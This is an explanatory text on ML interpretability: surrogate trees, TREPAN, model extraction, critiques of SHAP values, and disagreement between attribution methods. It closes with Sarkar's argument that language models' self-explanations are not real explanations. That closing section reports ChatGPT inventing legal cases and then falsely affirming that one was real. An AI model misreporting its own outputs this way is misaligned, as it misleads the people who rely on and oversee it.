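Bertsimas and Digalakis trained a tree on half of a set of records of patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. The tree had four levels and used five features. When they retrained it on all the records, it had two levels and used two features. Doubling the data is a large change, but hospitals do retrain models as records accumulate, and a doctor who had learned the first tree would have to learn a very different one.

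Bertsimas and Digalakis say that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) added noise to the training data for trees that predict the time until an event such as death, and found that the noise affected optimal and greedy trees in similar ways.

Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them. A random forest averages many trees, which makes its predictions more stable, but a reader can no longer follow a single path to each prediction.

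Bertsimas and Digalakis try to keep a single tree. They train many trees on random samples of the earlier data and many more on random samples of the full data, then pick the tree from the second group whose paths are closest on average to those in the first. In the sarcoma example, retraining with this method kept the same features and only moved one cutoff slightly. Across the six datasets, choosing the most stable tree instead of the most accurate one reduced the average distance from the earlier trees by 38% but lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.76.

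## Surrogate trees that imitate another model

A lender that keeps a black-box model can still describe it with a surrogate tree. The tree only has to match the model's outputs, whether or not the model predicts repayment well. Building and checking one takes four steps:

1. Collect inputs, which can be real applicants, invented ones or both.
2. Run the black-box model on each input and record its output.
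3. Fit a tree to those outputs, for example by repeated splitting as in the previous section.
4. Run the model and the tree on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting, and measure how closely the outputs match.

The last step, measuring the tree's fidelity, needs inputs that weren't used to fit the tree. A large enough tree can give each fitting input its own leaf, so it can match the model perfectly on those inputs even if it matches poorly on others.

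### Measuring fidelity

If the outputs are classes, such as approve and refuse, fidelity is the agreement rate:

fidelity = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

Here f is the original model and g is the tree. If the outputs are numbers, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

f̄ is the model's average output. An R² of 1 means that the tree matches the model exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving everyone the average. It can also be negative.

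Suppose an analyst fits a tree that tests only income to the loan model. The tree predicts 0.7 for high incomes and 0.3 for low ones. Each prediction differs from the model's by 0.2, so the average squared error is 0.04. The variance of the model's outputs is 0.08, so R² is 0.5. The applicant with a high income, low debt and a short history gets 0.7 from this tree instead of the model's 0.9. Adding a second level that tests debt for high incomes and history for low ones makes the tree match the model exactly, with an R² of 1.

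The two measures can give different impressions of the same tree. If the lender approves anyone whose output is at least 0.5, the one-test tree makes the same decision as the model for 75% of applicants. The rest are people with a low income and a long history, whom the model approves and the tree rejects.

Software may also define R² differently. R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model* describes a tool that limits trees to two levels by default to keep them readable. It calculates R² using the variance of the differences between the tree's and the model's predictions, not the average squared difference. A tree that predicted 0.1 more than the model for every applicant would therefore have an R² of 1.

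A surrogate tree can have high fidelity on average and still imitate the model poorly for a particular group. Suppose ten of 100 applicants are recent immigrants. If the tree agrees with the model on all 90 other applicants but on only five of the immigrants, its fidelity is 95% overall and 50% for immigrants. If a group made up only 5% of applicants, a tree with 95% overall fidelity could disagree with the model on every member of the group.

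Ten people are too few to measure the group's fidelity well. With five matches out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. The analyst can narrow this interval by creating made-up applicants who fit the group and running the model on them.

*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about decision trees, defines fidelity for each leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same prediction there. In the one-test loan tree, with the cutoff at 0.5, this probability is 100% for high incomes and 50% for low ones. A lender could show the figure beside each decision path, but would still need to check important groups separately because their members may be spread over many leaves.

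### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an early method for describing neural networks. It addresses a weakness of ordinary tree-growing, which runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. If 100 past applicants are split evenly four times, each group has only about six people, too few to choose the next test reliably.

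TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, a source of labels that it can query any number of times. When it needs more data at some point in the tree, it generates inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that point, and the network labels them. For example, at the point "low income, long history", it would fix those two features and draw the applicant's debt at random. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 real or generated inputs for each choice of test.

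The program draws a value for each remaining feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data. If income and history are linked, it will generate applicants who could not exist, as marginal SHAP does.

Many programs finish one branch of a tree before starting another. TREPAN grows the tree best-first, which means it next splits the node with the highest value of:

reach × (1 − fidelity)

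TREPAN scores each node by multiplying its reach, the estimated share of inputs that arrive there, by one minus its fidelity, the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the model. If the loan tree has tested income and the lender's cutoff is 0.5, the model approves everyone with a high income, so the high-income node has perfect fidelity and a score of 0. Half of all applicants reach the low-income node, where the tree agrees with the model half the time, so its score is 0.25 and TREPAN splits it next.

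TREPAN can use m-of-n tests, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For example, a test might require two of high income, low debt and long history. An ordinary tree needs five tests to express that rule. To find an m-of-n test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

A node becomes a leaf once it can be said with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 tests.

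They tried TREPAN on four datasets: 303 heart-disease patients, 468 DNA sequences that might be promoters (regions that help switch genes on), 20,000 DNA sequences that might code for proteins, and the voting records of 435 members of Congress. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that grew trees directly from the original data. All accuracy and fidelity figures come from cases held out of training.

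| Data | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in C4.5's tree | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

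The promoter results show how fidelity differs from accuracy. The tree classified 87.6% of the sequences correctly but matched the network's answer on only 85.7%. Because there are only two classes, either the tree or the network is right whenever they disagree. The figures therefore imply that the tree was right and the network wrong for about 6% of sequences. These cases raise the tree's accuracy but lower its fidelity to the network.

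TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on the promoters dataset was not statistically significant. So a lender that wants a readable model might get a more accurate one by imitating a black box than by training a tree on its records alone. If the lender used that tree to make decisions, the tree would no longer be a surrogate.

TREPAN's trees are less simple than they look, because one m-of-n test can list many conditions. Its trees averaged between 20.8 and 36.0 conditions, while C4.5's averaged 17.5, 11.2, 155.0 and 20.1. TREPAN's tree was clearly simpler than C4.5's only on the protein-coding problem. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units.

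### Model extraction

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed a method that invents more realistic inputs. It first describes the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with a bell-shaped distribution for every feature. Then it grows the tree one split at a time. To choose a split at a node, it does the following:

1. It calculates how likely each cluster is to produce an input that passes all the tests on the path to the node.
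2. It picks a cluster at random according to those probabilities.
3. It draws each feature from that cluster's distribution, cut off at the limits set by the path.
4. It repeats the draw many times, labels the inputs with the black-box model and chooses the split that reduces the Gini impurity most.

Suppose one cluster of applicants has high incomes and long histories, and another has low incomes and short histories. At a node for high incomes, most of the draws come from the first cluster, so most of the invented applicants have long histories. TREPAN would instead draw the applicants' histories from the whole population.

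An older method by Breiman and Shang, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that fail the node's tests. If one input in a thousand reaches a deep node, the method discards 999 for each one it keeps. Bastani and colleagues draw only inputs that reach the node. On two tasks, their trees had higher fidelity than born-again trees at every size they tried. They also beat ordinary trees on fidelity in all 12 further comparisons. For a random forest trained on prostate cancer data, their tree scored 0.900 and the ordinary tree 0.818 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

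They also prove that, as the number of invented inputs grows, the tree converges to the one that greedy splitting would produce with unlimited data. This removes the error from having too few samples, but does not guarantee that a tree of that size can match the black box. On data about students' grades, which run from 0 to 20, the tree's typical error was about 0.6 points when imitating a random forest and about 2.1 when imitating a neural network.

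*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) shows how a surrogate tree can expose a mistake. The researchers trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included a feature that reveals the answer, the time until recurrence. They then extracted ten small trees from forests trained on different samples. All ten trees tested the invalid feature, and six tested it first.

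A tree can also show that a feature matters only within a particular group. One surrogate tree, which imitated a forest that predicted diabetes, rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nail. A doctor suggested that these patients had recently seen a physician, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern existed in both the forest and the data. None of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, so a global ranking would have missed them.

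The branch described the forest correctly, but it would be a poor basis for deciding care. Patients who had not seen a doctor particularly needed preventive care, and a hospital that followed the forest's low-risk labels might withdraw help from patients whose check-ups were keeping them well.

### Local tree surrogates

A local surrogate imitates a model only around one input, so it can be small even if the whole model is complicated. LIME, described earlier, fits an additive formula as the surrogate. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a regression tree instead, because an additive formula cannot show how features interact.

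To explain a prediction for an image, their program paints over some segments in each of many copies and weights the copies, as LIME does. It then fits a tree to the black-box model's probabilities for the copies, starting with one level and adding more until the tree reaches the fidelity the user asked for. One tree covers several classes because separate trees could test different segments and give conflicting explanations.

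For one photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, a neural network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.56%. With the ball hidden, it gave "golden retriever" 98%. But it also gave "golden retriever" 91% with the ball visible and two of the segments around it hidden. The ball's influence depended on what surrounded it, and a tree can represent this dependence with successive tests.

Sokol and Flach add a step that makes part of the explanation exact. For each leaf, the program finds the version of the image that hides the fewest segments while still reaching that leaf. It then runs the black-box model on that version and replaces the leaf's average with the model's output.

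In the loan model, suppose we explain our applicant's 0.9 by comparing her with someone who has a low income, high debt and a short history. A local tree with one test checks whether the applicant keeps her own income. The unweighted averages in its leaves are 0.7 if she does and 0.1 if she does not. After the correction, the leaves give 0.9 and 0.1, which match the model's outputs for her as she is and for her with a low income and everything else unchanged. But if she had high debt as well as her high income, the tree would still give 0.9, while the model would give 0.5.

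Sokol and Flach describe explanations that come from the tree's structure as having "perfect fidelity", but they acknowledge that the tree's answers to other what-if questions can be wrong. They suggest running the black-box model directly to answer those questions. A tree that matched the model on every combination of segments could need one leaf per combination, which is 256 leaves for eight segments.

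The guarantee also requires each combination to correspond to exactly one input. This fails if the explanation groups incomes into ranges, because a program cannot turn a range back into a single income. For images, the result depends on how the program hides a segment. When it hid all but one segment of a dog photograph, the network gave "Eskimo dog" 77% with each hidden segment filled with its average colour, but 9% with the hidden segments filled with black.

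### The same outputs for different reasons

Fidelity alone can't establish that a surrogate tree "mirrors the computation" a model performs, although Bastani and colleagues write that a tree which approximates the model well does so. In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) fitted trees to several kinds of model trained on FICO credit-risk data.

| Original model | How it classifies an applicant | Fidelity with six levels | Nodes with six levels | Nodes for 100% fidelity |
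|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearest neighbours | by the most similar past cases | 94.0% | 111 | 353 |
| linear discriminant analysis | by a weighted sum of the features | 95.4% | 113 | 271 |
| neural network | by passing the features through layers of units | 94.2% | 101 | 325 |

None of these models runs through a sequence of tests, yet a tree could imitate each about equally well. The linear model needs one weight per feature, while the tree that reproduced its decisions needed 271 nodes. Di Castro and Bertini do not report whether they measured fidelity on fresh inputs, so the figures may be too high. Even if the figures are right, the trees do not reproduce the steps the models actually take.

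A surrogate can also test a feature that the model doesn't use, as in Rudin's example about race, or leave out one that it does use. Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests to predict students' grades, with gender among the features, and extracted a tree from each. Three of the trees didn't test gender, but their forests' average predictions for male and female students still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points. In the seven forests whose trees did test it, the gap was 0.31 to 0.70 points.

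Some of that gap may come from other features that differ between male and female students. Even so, an auditor can't conclude that the model ignores a feature just because it is missing from a small surrogate tree, since small trees have room only for the strongest effects.

The best response is to treat the tree as a source of hypotheses and test them on the original model. If a path suggests that debt lowered the output, the analyst can change the debt and run the model again. Bastani and colleagues ran similar checks on the diabetes forest, such as whether it would predict a lower risk for smokers over a certain age if they quit. The tree matched the forest on all four questions they checked, while a rival surrogate, a list of rules, matched it on three. Four questions are not many, but they test the tree's reasons more directly than an agreement rate does.

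The objection also matters less for some purposes. A regulator who wants to know which applicants a lender refuses needs only an accurate description of the model's outputs, which a high-fidelity tree provides. That description isn't enough for a refused applicant who asks which facts counted against her.

### Several trees that fit equally well

If two features carry nearly the same information, an analyst can often build equally good trees from either one. In the version of the loan data where income and credit history always agree, one tree tests income and then, for high incomes, debt. Another tests history and then, for long histories, debt. Both match the model for every real applicant, so both have an R² of 1, but they explain its predictions with different features.

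Testing the two trees on invented applicants can distinguish them. Over all eight combinations of the features, including those that never occur, the income tree has an R² of 0.5 and the history tree has an R² of −0.5. The income tree better describes how the program responds to its inputs, although neither tree is exact. This conclusion, like marginal SHAP values, depends on applicants who do not exist.

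Random sampling can also change the resulting tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and counted how often two trees had the same test, with the same cutoff, in the same position. With 2,000 samples per split, the average was 52% for their method and 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures rose to 67% and 25%.

High fidelity does not guarantee stability. *φ-Table* (2025) measured both for surrogates consisting of a table of coefficients, repeating the fit 20 times on each dataset. Fidelity was moderate for both concrete strength and California house prices, but the coefficients were stable for concrete strength and varied more for house prices than on any other dataset. These surrogates were not trees, but the reason for measuring fidelity and stability separately also applies to trees.

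*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) distinguishes two further properties of local surrogates. Stability means that explaining the same input twice gives much the same explanation. Regularity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Fixing a program's random seed can make its explanations identical every time, but Sokol and Flach point out that this gives only an illusion of stability.

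The analyst can answer this objection by extracting several trees and reporting what they share. If every tree tests income first, that finding does not depend on a single sample. The analyst can also search for the best tree instead of growing one greedily. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the methods for finding optimal trees also work for surrogates, with the black box's outputs in place of the original labels. This tree has the best possible balance of fidelity and size on those inputs, but another tree may be just as good.

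### Rare inputs

A surrogate is usually least reliable for unusual applicants. One cause is a shortage of data, which TREPAN and model extraction both address by generating inputs where the tree has too few. The other is the limit on the tree's size, which extra inputs don't remove.

Suppose 40% of applicants reach one node of a TREPAN tree, where the tree agrees with the model 90% of the time, and 5% reach another, where it agrees 50% of the time. TREPAN scores each node by multiplying the share of applicants who reach it by the rate of disagreement there. The scores are 0.04 and 0.025, so TREPAN improves the first node. This is the right choice for overall fidelity, but if the tree then reaches its size limit, the explanation remains wrong half the time for people at the second node.

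An analyst who cares about a small group can give its members more weight or fit a separate tree for them. The extra weight will make the tree fit other applicants less well, and a separate tree will give the reader more to study.

A program can sometimes avoid the problem by building an exact copy. Some methods convert a tree ensemble into a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Researchers also call the result a born-again tree, although the method differs from Breiman and Shang's. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that a program can limit the conversion to one region or to regions that contain data. A program can also check quickly whether two trees are equivalent by comparing their leaves, without sampling. However, a tree that reproduces a large ensemble exactly may be too big to read.

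The same survey describes hybrid models, which send some inputs to a readable model and the rest to a black box. A lender could use a short tree for the cases it handles well and the black box for the others. The tree's paths would then accurately explain the decisions made with it, and the lender would know which applicants still needed another kind of explanation.

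## Whether a correct Shapley value is a good explanation

With symmetry added, the uniqueness theorem supports the claim that the Shapley value is the only fair way to divide a prediction among its features. The usual argument for SHAP concludes from this that the Shapley value must be the right measure of each feature's importance. That doesn't follow, because a fair share of a payoff may not be what people mean by importance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, note that nobody has proved that Shapley values capture any property specific to explanation.

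### Credit for irrelevant features

For the loan applicant with a high income, low debt and a short history, the Shapley value of history is −0.05. Any nonzero value is odd here, because her income and debt fix the output at 0.9 whatever her history is.

Huang and Marques-Silva make this objection precise with a definition from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The only abductive explanation for this applicant's prediction is income and debt together, so her history is irrelevant. The notion of a redundant test on a tree path uses the same idea.

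An irrelevant feature is also never needed to change the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values could change the prediction if allowed to vary. Huang and Marques-Silva show that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. For this applicant, the contrastive explanations are income alone and debt alone.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a rule with much the same shape as the loan model. In loan terms, a strict lender approves people with a high income only if their debt is low, and people with a low income only if their history is long. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the base value is 0.5, and two applicants get these SHAP values:

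| Applicant | Decision | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high income, low debt, long history | approved | 0 | +0.375 | +0.125 |
| high income, debt not low, long history | refused | −0.25 | −0.375 | +0.125 |

Income is relevant for the first applicant, because a high income and low debt together guarantee approval, but its Shapley value is 0. History is irrelevant for the second applicant, because anyone with a high income and high debt is refused, but its Shapley value is +0.125.

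An irrelevant feature can even get the largest value. Suppose a program flags a loan application for review if it arrived online and exactly one of three documents is missing. Someone applies online with all three documents, so the program doesn't flag the application. Applying on paper would have made no difference, so applying online is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is +0.17, while each document gets −0.12.

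*A Refutation* proves that such cases exist however many features a model has. One of its constructions combines a strict rule with a lenient one. Suppose a lender normally requires a high income and low debt, but requires only a high income if the applicant has a guarantor. An applicant with a low income, high debt and a guarantor fails under both rules, so the guarantor is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is still +0.083.

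To see how common the problem is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 yes/no rules that use four yes/no features and don't always give the same answer (*Explainability is NOT a Game*, 2023). An irrelevant feature got a non-zero Shapley value in 99.67% of the rules, outranked a relevant feature in 61.72%, and had the largest value in 1.90%.

These percentages count a rule if the problem occurs for any of its 16 possible inputs. An irrelevant feature had the largest value in 1,664 of the 1,048,544 individual predictions, or about one in 630. Most of the rules are also arbitrary patterns of yes and no that no lender would use. The results show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in real models.

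### Whether SHAP answers a different question

A defender of SHAP can reply that relevance concerns what guarantees the output, whereas SHAP values describe how each fact moves the expected output away from the average. The review program flags 3 of the 16 possible applications, or 19%, but 38% of the online ones. Learning that the application arrived online therefore doubles the expected rate, and the SHAP value of +0.17 reflects this. The documents then bring the rate down to zero.

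This does not violate any property of the Shapley value. A feature must get zero if it never changes the expected output, whichever other features are known, but the online form changes the expected output for some combinations of known features.

This reply defends the calculation, but not the way people often describe it. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier paper on Shapley explanations, which said that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of zero. A refused applicant would naturally take "influence" to mean influence on her own result, which is closer to relevance.

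Relevance also has drawbacks as a measure of importance. A feature is either relevant or not, with no degrees between, and the answer can depend on how somebody describes the output. If the original lender approves anyone whose output is at least 0.5, a high income alone guarantees approval. Low debt then becomes irrelevant, even though it raised the applicant's output from 0.5 to 0.9. An abductive explanation must also guarantee the output for impossible inputs. When income and history always agree, every real applicant with low debt and a long history gets 0.9, but those two facts aren't an abductive explanation because some applicants who could not exist would share them and get a different output.

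Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". Their results justify this conclusion if an explanation is meant to find the facts that guarantee a prediction, but not for every other purpose.

Some researchers keep the Shapley formula but change the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problems solely to the use of expected outputs. Its alternative draws on a 1954 measure of voting power, in which a voter matters when their vote turns a losing group into a winning one. Features take the place of voters, and a group of features wins if it guarantees the prediction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) studies this value function and several related ones.

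For the loan applicant, a group of features has a payoff of 1 if it contains both income and debt, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for history. These values meet a requirement in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) that a feature's score be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

However, the new scores no longer show that income raised the expected output twice as much as debt did, or that either feature raised it at all. Features also get no credit for making a prediction 99% certain, only for guaranteeing it. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) moves further from SHAP. It rejects the Shapley value as a way to combine abductive explanations and uses other indices from game theory, such as one based on how many of these explanations include a feature.

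### Interactions that SHAP values hide

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, questions additivity, a property Shapley used in his original derivation of the Shapley value. Young's derivation uses consistency instead. Additivity means that if a lender adds two models together, each feature's Shapley value in the combined model is the sum of its Shapley values in the two models. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls this property "not nearly so innocent" as the others.

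Additivity suits models that add up their features. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP values match most people's idea of importance. They are less informative when a model multiplies features together.

Suppose a model's output is the product of two independent features that both average zero. If their values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1, and SHAP gives each feature 0.5. Raising the first feature by 1 would increase the output by only 0.1, while raising the second by 1 would increase it by 10. Kumar and colleagues show that the split is equal for such models whatever the features' values.

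An equal split is a reasonable way to share credit here, because knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at zero. But it doesn't show how the output responds to each feature, or even that the features work together.

Shapley interaction indices address the second problem by giving some of the credit to pairs of features. For features i and j, the index is:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

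The sum runs over every group S that contains neither feature, and s is the size of S. The bracket on the right is the amount the two features add jointly minus the amounts they add separately. For high income and low debt, this is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.1 when S is empty. It is also 0.1 when S contains the short history, so the index is 0.1.

The SHAP interaction values described earlier use this index and also include an interaction of 0.1 between income and history. A feature's individual effect is its SHAP value minus half of each of its interactions. For history, this is −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.1.

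A reader who sees history's −0.1 next to its +0.1 interaction with income can tell that the high income cancels the effect of the short history. The ordinary SHAP value of −0.05 does not show this.

Interaction indices make an explanation harder to read. The 21 loan facts that AlMarri and colleagues used would form 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three. Listing the interactions of every possible group would describe the model's expected outputs completely, but it would take about two million numbers. The indices also don't solve the other problem. In the product example, they would assign the whole output of 1 to the pair, without showing that the output is much more sensitive to the second feature.

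### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the game fits people's questions badly. They draw on social science research which found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP values explain one such contrast, between the model's output and its average output. But the average may be an outcome that nobody expects. In the loan data where income and history always agree, the base value is 0.4, and no applicant gets that output.

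An analyst can partly fix this by choosing a more suitable comparison group. A harder problem is that SHAP averages over every order in which features can be added, while people consider some contrasts more useful than others. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature, because every long-winged beetle needed it, whereas either mutation would have worked. If a long-winged beetle with one mutation is compared with a beetle that had neither the right temperature nor a mutation, SHAP would give the temperature and the mutation half the credit each.

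People who ask for an explanation often want to know what to do next. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one feature, x, and an output of 2 − (x − 1)². The feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a SHAP value of +2. That output is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but the positive SHAP value might lead her to conclude that a higher x would help her further.

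### Limits on predicting the effect of a change

This problem is not confined to unusual curves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on what attributions can reveal about how a model responds when a feature changes. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The attributions add up to the output minus the average output.
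- If a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution.
- The feature can take many values, and some of the background data lie outside the range of changes under study.
- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

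SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the first two conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a line from a reference input to the actual input.

Suppose a person uses attributions to test whether raising an applicant's income would raise the model's output for her. The theorem compares the rate at which the test correctly gives a yes, for the model in the family where that rate is lowest, with the rate at which it wrongly gives a yes, for the model where that rate is highest. The first rate is never higher than the second, so the test's guaranteed performance is no better than guessing. The same is true of a test for whether the output responds to the feature at all.

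Three models that use only income illustrate why. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output.

| Model | Output at $50,000 | Effect of a slightly higher income | Average output | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | raises it | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | lowers it | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | raises it | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Models A and B have the same SHAP value but respond in opposite ways near $50,000. Models A and C respond in the same way there but have opposite SHAP values, because their outputs for other applicants differ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for every combination of attribution and nearby behaviour, a flexible family of models contains one that has both.

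The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that attributions always mislead. For a linear model, they can correctly identify a feature's effect. The theorem doesn't apply to the loan model, because each of its features has only two values. A defender of attributions could also hope that real training produces models for which attributions work better than in the worst case.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that hope on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 cases per network. To find the right answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of each case, with one feature changed by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing, both at finding the direction of a feature's effect and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to.

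On simple tabular data, methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input could do better. These included LIME and the gradient, which is the slope of the output at that input. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to test it. At 20 runs per feature, testing 21 loan features would take 420 runs, far fewer than exact SHAP values need. These tests also answer the applicant's question directly, such as how much her predicted chance of repaying would rise if she owed $2,000 less.

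These tests cover only the changes that somebody tries, and changing one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations. For example, the strict lender's first applicant would still be approved with either a low income or a short history, but not both. Some altered inputs may also describe people who could not exist, as with marginal SHAP.

### When attribution methods disagree

An analyst unsure whether to trust SHAP might check its answer against another method's. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that the methods often disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Almost all the time, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.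 All but one thought the sizes of the numbers could not be compared between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the common features that are in the same position in both explanations. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on records of criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

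Agreement depended heavily on the type of data:

- For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
- The methods disagreed more on the loan records, which had 20 features instead of seven.
- For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches of the image. Two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

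Some of the higher scores are partly due to comparing lists that include most of the features. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, so any two lists share at least three. Two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 68% of responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed, although this partly reflects the choice of pairs. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option. But in 86% of responses about how to resolve a disagreement, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

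Sarpong and Commey reply that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because they rest on different assumptions. One pattern in the results supports them. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of it. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. But the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. The first pair measures how the output responds to a small change in a feature, while the second estimates how much the feature contributed. These quantities differ in the earlier product example, so the two pairs needn't agree.

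A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a person can infer from one kind of attribution. Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but it doesn't establish that, because it would hold even if every method agreed.

Some disagreement is simply estimation error. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP program's results with exact Shapley values, the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. Different assumptions don't justify an inaccurate estimate, so an analyst should check the program's accuracy before looking for deeper reasons for the disagreement.

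*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about their predictions, with a setting for how much agreement to require. This could make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how changing a feature would affect the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are more informative on that point because they compared each method with the model's behaviour.

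### Questions that SHAP values do answer

SHAP values can explain how the facts about an applicant moved the model's estimate from the average for a chosen group to her result. A lender who gives an applicant these values should tell her who is in the group and that the values don't predict how changing any of those facts would affect her result.

SHAP values for many applicants can show which features account for most of the variation in a model's outputs. Kumar and colleagues accept that these values may help guide an investigation but doubt that they can settle specific questions, such as whether a model is inappropriately biased. If a feature that should be harmless has large SHAP values, a developer has good reason to look at the data and run direct tests.

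A non-zero exact marginal value also proves that a model uses a feature, since a feature it doesn't use always gets zero. But a feature that the model uses can still get zero for some applicants. The strict lender's first applicant, for example, gets zero for income, although income determines which of the lender's two rules applies to her. When features are independent, any feature that the model uses will get a non-zero value for at least some applicants, so an auditor should check many applicants before concluding that a model doesn't use a feature.

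## The argument against asking a language model to explain itself

A lender that uses a language model to assess applicants could skip SHAP and surrogate trees and simply ask the model why it gave someone 0.9. Sarkar argues that the reply would not explain the 0.9, however sensible it sounded. His argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of an output, as researchers in explainable AI use the word, must draw on the process that produced the output.
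2. When someone asks a language model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. This new run has no access to information about the process behind the output.
3. The text it produces is therefore not an explanation of the output.
4. Programs compute SHAP and LIME values from the model itself, so those values do count as explanations.

Sarkar calls a language model's explanation of its own answer an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. He doesn't think it helps to ask for the answer and the explanation in one prompt. The request may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation still has no connection to the process that produced the answer.

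He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. This apparent check was as unreliable as the first output because it came from the same source.

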